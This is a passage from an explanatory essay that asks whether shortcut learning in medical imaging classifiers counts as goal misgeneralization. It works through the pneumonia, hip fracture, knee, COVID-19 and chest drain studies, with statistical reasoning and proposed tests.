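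The first term on the right is the evidence from the lungs, or how much more likely their appearance is with pneumonia than without it. The second is the log-odds of pneumonia at that hospital before anyone has examined the image. At Mount Sinai the odds were 14,515 to 27,881, or 0.52. At the NIH they were 1,353 to 110,767, or 0.012. Moving an image from the NIH to Mount Sinai therefore multiplies its odds of pneumonia by about 43, which adds 3.75 to the natural log-odds.

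The table shows the resulting probability of pneumonia for three imaginary images.

| Appearance of the lungs | At Mount Sinai | At the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times likelier with pneumonia | 84% | 11% |
| Equally likely either way | 34% | 1.2% |
| 4 times likelier without pneumonia | 12% | 0.3% |

A fairly healthy-looking patient at Mount Sinai is slightly more likely to have pneumonia than a suspicious-looking patient at the NIH. A network that ranks them in that order makes the best use of the pooled data, but a radiologist who wanted a reading of the lungs would call the ranking a mistake.

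The cross-entropy penalty pushes a network towards these probabilities. On the pooled collection, a network that always outputs the overall prevalence of 10.3% has an average penalty of 0.33. If it outputs each hospital's own prevalence instead, the penalty falls by a third, to 0.22, even though the network has used no information from the lungs. Kina and Petersen describe this as the ordinary result of unconstrained training, which matches the predictions in each group to the disease's prevalence in that group. Their fix adjusts for the difference in prevalence.

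The hospital term matters less as the evidence in the lungs becomes stronger. If an appearance were 10,000 times more likely with pneumonia than without it, the probability of pneumonia would exceed 99% at either hospital. Chest X-rays rarely provide such strong evidence. Zech and colleagues note that doctors also need the patient's history and symptoms to diagnose pneumonia, and that shrinking the images to 224 × 224 pixels discards useful detail. Without this information, the hospital becomes a more useful cue.

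Adding the same number to every patient's log-odds doesn't change how the patients are ranked, and the AUC depends only on that ranking. If the pooled network treated every Indiana image as coming from a high-prevalence hospital, its probabilities would be far too high, but its AUC there would not fall. A shortcut based on the hospital lowers the AUC at a new site only if it raises some patients' scores more than others.

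### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by assembling five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall prevalence of pneumonia was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
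| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal prevalence, the network did about equally well on test images from its training hospitals and on those from Indiana. Any imbalance raised the AUC on the pooled test, and a larger imbalance raised it more. This is the best evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. It also addresses the suspicion that Mount Sinai's patients scored higher only because they looked sicker, since the pooled AUC also rose in the last two rows, where most of the pneumonia was at the NIH.

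The Indiana results are less certain. The AUC was lower after training with every kind of imbalance, but with so few cases the confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 in the first row, 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced one). If the decline is real, it has at least two possible causes, which the experiment doesn't distinguish. Some Indiana images may resemble Mount Sinai's more than others do, which would raise their scores for no medical reason. Or a network that can lower its penalty by recognizing the hospital may learn less about lungs, which would be a loss of ability.

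### Was the objective correct?

Goal misgeneralization requires that the training objective be correct and that several goals satisfy it during training. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a flawed specification, for which "the optimal behavior for this score function is undesirable". On the pooled X-rays, the optimal behaviour includes adding the hospital's log-odds of pneumonia. If the developers wanted the model to judge only the lungs, the pneumonia case is at least partly a specification failure by that criterion.

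In CoinRun, by contrast, going right earned the agent no more reward during training than getting the coin. In one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, a mouse was supposed to find cheese that they placed at random within a region around the upper right corner. Heading for the corner was therefore an imperfect strategy even during training, but the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large. The pneumonia model differs from both agents because combining information about the hospital with information from the lungs scored better in training than the intended task did.

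D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, make almost the same distinction without talking about goals. They call it a structural failure when the best predictor on the training data has to use the misleading cue, so networks trained in the same way should show the same defect. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on data like the training set but behave differently elsewhere. The defect can then change with something as arbitrary as the random numbers that training starts from.

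Zech and colleagues did not report comparing repeated training runs, but their prevalence experiment suggests the failure was structural, because the networks' advantage on the pooled test grew as the hospital became more informative about pneumonia.

A defender of the goal misgeneralization reading can reply that the labels were correct. Nobody labelled an image "pneumonia" because it came from Mount Sinai, and a perfect reader of X-rays would have matched the labels without knowing the hospital. On this view, the objective was sound but the data were too narrow, because they came from two hospitals with very different pneumonia prevalence. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data as a remedy and give shortcuts in image classification as an example of missing diversity. The balanced collection also supports this reply, because the gap between the pooled test and Indiana almost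 vanished even though the label sources and the penalty were the same.

I find the reply only half convincing, because adding data from more places can create the problem. Compton and colleagues compared networks trained at one hospital with networks trained on that hospital plus a second, for nine diagnostic labels and every pairing of four datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when patients are grouped by hospital and by whether they have the disease. Adding the second hospital lowered it in 43% of the 108 settings, even though the test included patients from that hospital. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others.

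Pneumonia was among the most badly affected labels. Compton and colleagues suggest that because pneumonia is hard to recognise, a network gains more from knowing the hospital. Equalising the prevalence helped in 45 of the 47 cases, but the two-hospital network outperformed the one-hospital network in only 33 of those. Diversity in the training data matters when it breaks the link between hospital and disease, and merely collecting more images may strengthen that link.

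It is also doubtful that the labels were correct in the sense the reply needs. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their software for Mount Sinai counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the NIH or Indiana. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) compared NIH labels with those that other groups had given to the same images. Agreement on positive cases was generally poor. For pneumonia, the F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true cases found, was as low as 10%.

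Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should treat "NIH pneumonia" as a separate category. If they are right, part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% comes from different labelling rules, and a network that identifies the hospital also learns which rule applies. Even a network that read lungs perfectly would then score lower if it ignored the hospital. The evidence for different labelling rules is partly indirect, and nobody has measured how much of the gap they explain.

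### When the outcome already contains the treatment

An older pneumonia study shows a purer case of specification failure. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. The models used patient records instead of images. One learning method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

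The pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their risk of death to below average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission could have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it in that model by changing one weight.

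Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 of the patients, 10.86% of whom had died. It also learned the asthma pattern, and it assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

The fault lies in the label, which records whether patients died after doctors had treated them, while the admission decision depends on what would happen without that treatment. A perfect predictor of the recorded outcome would still assign a lower risk to patients with asthma. An ordinary test set uses the same kind of outcome, so learning the asthma pattern improves the model's test score, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He adds that the model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to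 choose treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen under the usual care.

More data would not help either, because records from other hospitals would show the same pattern wherever doctors treat asthma in the same way. Caruana and colleagues consider removing the asthma feature, leaving patients with asthma out of the data, or recording those patients as deaths, which they admit would confuse care with dying. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) gives an example of editing such a model so that asthma leaves the predicted risk at its average level, and calls the change conservative because the true risk may be higher. All of these repairs require someone who knows what the records leave out.

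The X-ray model falls between this case and CoinRun. Its labels were at least meant to describe what was in the image, and rearranging the existing data removed most of the incentive to use the hospital. But on the data as the researchers first pooled them, a model that ignored the hospital would have scored lower, whereas a CoinRun agent lost no points by seeking the coin, as its developers wanted.

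### The pneumonia model under the three checks

The model can mostly still do the intended task when the hospital no longer helps. A pure hospital detector would have an AUC of about 0.5 inside any single hospital, and the pooled network scored 0.733, 0.805 and 0.815. The drop from 0.931 is largely due to the loss of easy pairs, in which knowing the hospital was enough to rank a patient with pneumonia above one without it. The network is still far from a useful diagnostic tool. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of the Indiana pneumonia cases, it also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia. Since the researchers set a new threshold for each test set, these figures don't show what would happen if a clinic kept the threshold chosen on the pooled images, which is where a wrong assumption about prevalence would do the most harm.

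The evidence that the errors follow the shortcut is good but incomplete. The prevalence experiment shows that the hospital influenced the scores in whichever direction training had rewarded. However, Zech and colleagues did not publish the pooled network's accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients at each hospital under one common threshold, so the size of the effect on individual diagnoses is unknown. The results also do not show that the network came close to the best possible score at naming hospitals, which the label "detect hospital" would require.

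No one has reported the light-tuning check on this network. The closest work is *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), which describes a pneumonia classifier trained to be insensitive to whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. That classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. But the method changes how a network learns from the start, so it can't be used to find out what Zech and colleagues' network had already learned. The AUCs within each hospital are more useful here because they show a moderate ability without any tuning, even if portable scanners account for some of it.

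The pneumonia model is therefore a weak example of goal misgeneralization. It detected pneumonia from the lungs moderately well and also used what it could infer about the hospital, which its training objective rewarded.

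## What is left of a diagnostic model when the shortcut is taken away?

The pneumonia model still ranked patients moderately well when all of them came from one hospital. Some of the same researchers also built a model for hip fractures and gave it a stricter test, in which patients with and without a fracture were matched on nearly everything the hospital had recorded. The model did no better than guessing. A network that relies entirely on shortcuts would get this result whether or not it could recognise a fracture, so the test does not prove that the model lacked that ability.

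### A hip fracture model on matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai in New York for *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. About 3% of the images showed a fracture. They also gathered five facts about each patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, department, date and whether the order was marked "priority".

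Their model was simpler than the title suggests. They took a network that others had trained on everyday photographs and used it unchanged to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. They then compressed these into ten principal components, the combinations of those numbers that capture the most variation between images. They fitted a separate logistic regression to the ten components for fractures and for each of the other 19 variables.

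The image predicted all 20 variables better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 for fractures, 0.79 for priority orders, 0.98 for the scanner's brand and 1.00 for telling the two most common scanner models apart. Cajas and colleagues cite this study as a case where the scanner predicted fractures perfectly, but the perfect score was for telling those two scanner models apart. Still, a model that used only variables about how the hospital handled the case, without any image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

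Badgeley and colleagues built four small test sets to find out what the image model was relying on. Each set combined the same 207 fracture images with about as many images without a fracture, and the researchers chose the non-fracture images in a different way for each set. The counts in the table come from an earlier preprint with the same title by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018).

| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUC | Fractures flagged | Other images flagged |
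|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched for all five patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched for patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The model flagged about as many fractures as before, because the fracture images were the same and the threshold was almost unchanged, but it raised more false alarms. It flagged 63% of patients without a fracture whose recorded circumstances resembled a fracture patient's, compared with 23% of randomly chosen patients without a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it predicted fractures indirectly, through these circumstances.

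Matching for age and sex alone barely changed the AUC, so a team that had stopped there might have concluded that the model was relying on the bone's appearance. Even the AUC of 0.67 in the third row is poor evidence of that, because matching removes only the cues the researchers listed, and those patients still differed in how the hospital had handled them.

### What chance performance leaves open

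The last row of the table shows that the model's output contained little information about fractures beyond what the matched variables supplied. It is less clear what information the model held internally, because a model that only detects markers and one that guesses at random would both score about 0.5 here, and a network that gives the bone a little weight might too.

Suppose that a network's score is a weighted sum of two kinds of evidence,

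score = a · s + b · m

where *s* is evidence from the shortcut and *m* is evidence from the bone. In a perfectly matched test set, *s* is distributed in the same way among patients with and without a fracture. Let *m* be higher by δ, on average, in those with one. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, then

AUC = Φ( bδ / √(2(a² + b²)) )

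where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If b is zero, the AUC is 0.5 however large δ is. If δ is 2, the bone evidence alone would give an AUC of 0.92, which is very good. But if the network gives the shortcut ten times as much weight as the bone, its AUC on the matched set is only 0.56. The 95% confidence interval for the hip model's last result runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the result is compatible with a network that computes excellent evidence of fractures and almost ignores it.

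Whether such a network is likely depends on how it was trained. When the shortcut is imperfect, good evidence from the bone improves the predictions, so training should give it some weight. Logistic regression does this particularly well because it has few weights to set. The hospital variables at Mount Sinai were informative but far from perfect, so if the ten components had contained strong evidence of fractures, the fit would probably have used it and the AUC on the matched set would have been well above 0.5. When a shortcut matches the labels perfectly, training need not give the medical evidence any weight, so we can infer much less from chance performance about whether that evidence is present.

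Another of Badgeley and colleagues' experiments, in which they fitted models to the ten image components together with the recorded variables, comes close to a tuning test. Because the recorded variables already identify the scanner, such a model can use the components for whatever else they contain. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the AUC of 0.89, but adding it to the patient and hospital variables together raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. The improvement might come from information about the bone, or from facts about the patient that were poorly recorded. Body mass index, for example, was often missing, so the researchers had to estimate it.

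The components probably contained little information about fractures. The ten together covered 68% of the variation in the 2,048 numbers, and scanner model was the variable that best explained the differences between images for eight of them. A fracture can be a thin line in a small part of the picture, and the researchers had shrunk each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels before the network processed it. They also had only 572 fracture images for training, which they suggest may have contributed to the model's reliance on other variables.

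Hip X-rays do contain enough information to detect fractures without the shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same matching test on an earlier model by Gale and colleagues, trained on emergency patients in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the random test set and the fully matched one. Gale's model located the hip joint, cropped the image around it, and examined the joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. It also had about twice as many training images as Badgeley's model, and 12% of them showed a fracture. The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match, which made the test easier, but unrecorded cues are unlikely to explain a score of 0.99.

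The Mount Sinai model is therefore more likely to be a capability failure than a case of goal misgeneralization. Refitting its final layer on matched training data would test this, but Badgeley and colleagues matched only the test sets. With 572 fractures available, a matched training set could have about 1,140 images. The layer could be refit once on the ten components and once on all 2,048 numbers. If the first refit succeeded, the ten components contained evidence of fracture that the original weights did not use. If only the second succeeded, the compression had removed that evidence. If both failed, either the network's features lacked the evidence or there were too few images to find it.

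Even a successful refit would be awkward for the goal misgeneralization reading. The researchers adjusted only the final weights, so the model's features are identical to those of the pretrained network it started from. Any ability the refit revealed would come from the training on everyday photographs, with no contribution from the fracture labels. It would still count as an ability under Shah and colleagues' wording, which compares tuning with training from scratch.

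### When the image holds no answer

A model can also score at chance on matched data because nobody could do the task from the images. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling deliberately chose such a task in 2024. They trained convolutional networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided certain foods and drinks. ZME Science reports accuracies of 63% for avoiding refried beans and 73% for avoiding beer.

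Accuracy figures like these depend on how common each habit is, because always giving the more common answer can score well. The researchers say the predictions were still not the result of "mere chance". But Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes them as writing, "The models are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

The networks more likely picked up on where and how each X-ray was taken. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* lists differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site among the cues. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same collection, trained a network to identify the clinical centre from the X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. The study also found that patients' demographics and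 outcomes differed considerably between centres. If diets differ too, a network could use the centre alone to predict them. For example, if 70% of patients avoid beer at one centre and 30% at another of the same size, a network that recognises the centre and gives the more common answer there will be right 70% of the time.

Efforts to remove these cues were only marginally successful. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the researchers stopped the algorithm from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before, and that it could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Any matched test set has the same problem, because a network that remains above chance after matching may be using a cue that nobody thought to match.

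Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the knee networks would count as capability failures, because no amount of light tuning should enable them to infer a person's diet from the joint. But the term normally implies that a better network or more data would help, and here neither would. "Wrong goal" fits no better, since the researchers never expected the intended task to be possible.

The knee may still be somewhat informative, because an X-ray can carry traces of a patient's sex, age or weight, and these may be related to drinking beer. An experiment could settle this by matching patients for those traits, as well as for centre, machine and year, and then refitting the final layer. The accuracy should fall to chance and stay there. If it didn't, another unrecorded cue would be a more plausible explanation than an effect of beans on the knee.

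The hip model may be partly in the same position, because it received shrunken X-rays. If a fine fracture is no longer visible after the shrinking, no network can find it in the smaller image.

### COVID-19 and two collections of X-rays

In the first months of the pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. The teams had usually taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach to find out what such networks learned.

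They assembled two datasets. The first combined the 112,120 NIH X-rays from the pneumonia study, none of which showed COVID-19, with 408 images that volunteers had gathered from scientific articles and websites. COVID-19 cases made up 312 of the 408. The second dataset was meant to be less confounded, because both parts came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 images without COVID-19 from one hospital and 1,596 images with COVID-19 taken at several hospitals in a different period.

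The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Those trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from Spain and 0.70 on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the predictive performance. They are measuring from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, so the margin above chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

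In the Spanish dataset, every image from one source showed COVID-19 and no image from the other did. This link between source and disease was much stronger than in the pneumonia study, where strong evidence in the lungs could still outweigh the hospital's influence on the answer. Here, a network that has identified the source can't improve its answer by examining the lungs, and a method that forces it to ignore the source would also force it to ignore the disease. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and says that the usual techniques for weakening such associations don't work when the association is perfect.

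DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. But when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the AUC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

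The AUC of 0.76 observed at the new site combines medical skill with shortcuts that still help and shortcuts that now hurt, in unknown proportions, so it doesn't measure the skill alone. In both datasets, the source with the COVID-19 cases had a higher share of men. This would help a network that could recognise a patient's sex, but only a little, since sex alone would give an AUC of about 0.54 on the Spanish images. The direction of the X-ray beam is a shortcut that reverses. In the first dataset, front-to-back images were less common in the source with COVID-19 cases (26% against 40%), but in Spain they were far more common in that source (58% against 5%). A network that had learned from the first dataset to treat such images as a sign of health, and used nothing else, would have an AUC of about 0.23 in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues' conclusion that genuine signs of disease account for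 only a minority of the performance is plausible, but they did not measure that share directly.

### What the altered images showed

To identify the cues, the researchers first made saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influenced a network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted the letters or tokens that mark the patient's left or right side, and others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

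They then used a pair of image-generating networks to show what distinguished the two groups of images. One network, G, learned to alter an X-ray without COVID-19 so that it looked like one with it, and the other, F, learned the reverse. Two more networks tried to tell the altered images from real ones, and G and F improved by fooling them. This alone would allow G to replace the patient's X-ray with a completely different one. The researchers therefore added a penalty for failing to recover the original after a round trip,

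‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁

which is the total difference, pixel by pixel, between an image *x* and the version that has gone through both networks. The penalty encourages G to keep most of the image and change what separates the groups. Comparing an X-ray before and after the alteration then reveals those differences.

The generated images had changes in the brightness of both lungs, as radiologists would expect with COVID-19. They also had added or missing side markers and brighter or darker borders. DeGrave and colleagues take the lung changes as evidence that neural networks can learn genuine signs of the disease. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the classifiers had learned those signs, because separate networks generated the images. Differences in contrast between the two sources could also explain some of the lung changes.

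The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite group. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave says this means the classifiers used the features that the generating networks had changed. However, those networks changed lungs, markers and borders together, so the test can't show how much each one mattered.

Editing one feature at a time is more informative. The researchers swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without it. In the healthy image, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to an even chance. In the other image, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another healthy image, moving the shoulders up to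 the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the log-odds by about 6.5.

These examples show that the marker strongly influenced the output but was not the only cue. Something else in the COVID-19 image, perhaps the lungs or another trace of the source, kept the probability at 99%.

### Could the COVID-19 networks have read the lungs?

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, a task that, unlike the one in the knee study, is possible at least to a moderate standard. They trained one on images from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and months, and the other on COVIDx, a public dataset of similar size. The table gives each network's AUC on new images from its own dataset and on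 three outside collections.

| Trained on | Own dataset | Wisconsin | Spain | Multi-hospital US collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford network scored much lower in its own test but considerably higher everywhere else. Its steady results suggest that a network of this kind can reach an AUC of roughly the high 0.70s without using clues about where an image came from, so a score of 1.00 should have raised suspicion. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to detect artificial changes in sharpness or contrast, using only normal X-rays. With no training on COVID-19, these networks separated the positive and negative images in COVIDx with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81.

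The COVID-19 case resembles CoinRun more closely than the pneumonia case does. The coin was always at the end of the level, and the source of an image almost always indicated whether the patient had COVID-19, so the training data did not separate the intended task from the shortcut. But the CoinRun agent could have collected every coin, whereas Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a network restricted to the lungs would make many mistakes. Recognising the source was therefore a better strategy in training than diagnosing from the lungs.

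DeGrave and colleagues trained their networks to report 14 other findings alongside COVID-19, including ordinary pneumonia, which is one reason to think the networks may have had an unused ability. Only some of the NIH images showed pneumonia, so recognising an image's source was not enough to detect it, and training favoured learning something about lungs. Those lung features might also help detect COVID-19, even if the COVID-19 output gave them little weight. This makes goal misgeneralization more plausible here than for the hip model, but it remains unproven.

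Refitting a network's final layer could test whether any diagnostic ability remains without the shortcut. A researcher would freeze the features of a network trained on the NIH and web images, then refit only the COVID-19 output on a few hundred images from hospitals that supplied both positive and negative cases. The Spanish and multi-hospital American collections that Zhang and colleagues used are public and could provide the images for tuning and testing. Repeating the refit on a network trained only on everyday photographs would show how much of the ability came from the medical training. A third network, trained on the COVID-19 labels without the 14 other findings, would show whether the ability came from learning those findings.

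The target should be an AUC of about 0.75, not 0.99. If the frozen network reached it with a few hundred images and the photograph network did not, the frozen network could already recognise COVID-19 even though it had relied mainly on the source of the images. If both networks performed equally, whether well or badly, the near-perfect scores in the original tests would be no evidence that the network had learned anything useful about COVID-19 in training.

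## Do chest drains and ink marks show a wrong goal or only harder cases?

In the COVID-19 study, swapping one marker between two X-rays gave clearer evidence of a shortcut than the drop in AUC between datasets did. Similarly, the evidence for a shortcut is clearer for surgical ink than for chest drains. Researchers have mostly studied drains by comparing patients with and without them, and disease may be easier to see in one group than in the other. For ink, researchers photographed the same moles with and without markings on the skin, so differences between moles can't explain the result.

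### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

On an X-ray, the edge of a collapsed lung often appears only as a thin line with a darker area outside it. A chest drain is usually easier to see than that line, and it normally means treatment has already begun.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. John Zech, who led the pneumonia study, had released the network as a reproduction of a widely cited model. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) images in the test set as "chest drain" or "no chest drain".

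The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Because 80% of the collapses in the test set had a drain, treated patients largely determined the overall figure. (Weighting the two AUCs by these shares gives 0.91 instead of 0.87, so the three figures probably don't all rest on the same set of images.)

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, was 0.90 for collapses with a drain and 0.60 for those without. Some of this difference may arise because there were only a quarter as many undrained collapses. If the researchers counted the same false alarms against both groups, and the network found both kinds of collapse equally well, the value would still fall from 0.90 to about 0.69. The AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is, so it is the better measure here.

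The difference matters because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator or hospital could approve such a model based on its overall result, even though it performs worst on the patients who most need a diagnosis.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern with new networks and a second collection of X-rays. They trained on CheXpert, a set of 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested on both CheXpert and NIH images. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. The table gives the average AUC over three training runs.

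| Training images | CheXpert, drains | CheXpert, no drains | NIH, drains | NIH, no drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.644 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

The networks did better on drained patients in every row, but they didn't rely only on drains. In both "no drains" columns, neither the collapsed-lung images nor the comparison images contained drains, so a network that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.5. The actual AUCs are higher and rise with more training data, which suggests that the networks also learned to recognise something else about a collapsed lung, or about the patients who have one.

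Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of one network's features, in which images with similar features lie close together. The pneumothorax images were clearly separated from the others, but pneumothorax images with and without drains overlapped. If the network detected only drains, the pneumothorax images without drains would lie among the images without pneumothorax. Such maps distort distances, so this is only weak evidence, but it agrees with the AUCs.

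### Could the undrained collapses simply be harder to see?

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that their results validate earlier findings about networks using drains as a shortcut. The gap in AUC doesn't prove this by itself, because doctors don't choose at random who gets a drain. They often drain a large collapse but leave a small one to heal if the patient is stable. If large collapses are easier to see, even a network that ignored drains would do better on patients who had a drain.

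A moderate difference in visibility would be enough to produce the whole gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. With only one kind of evidence, the formula used for the hip fracture model reduces to AUC = Φ(δ/√2), where δ is the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of patients with and without the disease. An AUC of 0.94 corresponds to a δ of 2.2 and an AUC of 0.77 to a δ of 1.0, so undrained collapses would only have to stand out about half as clearly as drained ones.

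Their paper includes two examples of how much a case's difficulty can affect performance. The hip fracture model from Adelaide probably didn't depend on shortcuts, because it kept an AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched the patients. It still missed 10% of subtle fractures, compared with 1.9% of all fractures. The second example is a network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained to separate normal from abnormal limb X-rays. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware counted as an abnormality in that task, so detecting it was correct. The gap of 0.22 is larger than the one for drains, and the researchers attribute the lower AUC to subtle signs and unreliable labels.

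It's also possible that the drained collapses were the smaller ones. A drain lets the air out, so an X-ray taken a day later may show a much smaller collapse than the one that was treated. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Oakden-Rayner that documented positive labels on post-treatment images in the NIH collection. If the lung has fully re-expanded in such an image, the drain may be the only visible sign that matches the label. A network that responded to the drain would be doing what its training rewarded, so this is partly a specification failure.

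Neither drain study reports the size of the collapses, so we can't tell from their AUCs which of these effects is larger. Another collection, SIIM-ACR, has the data needed to find out, because a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel and another group made drain labels for the same images, which Kina and Petersen used. A researcher could count the pixels inside each outline, pair drained and undrained collapses of similar size, and compare the AUCs again. If the gap disappeared, size would be the likely explanation. If most of it remained, the drain would be a more likely explanation, though the position of the air and the quality of the image would still need checking.

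A result about men and women has the same ambiguity. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that networks trained on CheXpert detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers balanced the data for drains, and they concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of it. But balancing for drains also balances anything correlated with them. If undrained collapsed lungs are harder to see and one sex has more of them, balancing would shrink the gap even for a network that ignored drains.

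Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, without using the drain labels. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the cluster with many errors and 84% in the cluster with few. The network's features therefore differ between drained and undrained patients, but either the tube or the lung could explain the difference. Probes of a network's layers, such as those Pedersen and colleagues applied to the chest X-ray model MedCLIP, have a similar limit because they show what information is present, not whether the network's answer depends on it.

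### The patients missing from the comparison

The two explanations lead to different predictions about patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. Such patients exist because doctors also use drains to remove fluid, and a drain can stay in place after the lung has re-expanded. A network that relies on drains should often flag these patients by mistake, while one that only detects large collapses more easily should not.

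The tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues included no such patients, so they couldn't reveal these false alarms. This is like testing three of the four groups in the invented marker example and leaving out "healthy, marker". Kina and Petersen built test sets with equal numbers of images in all four groups, which is the right design for this question.

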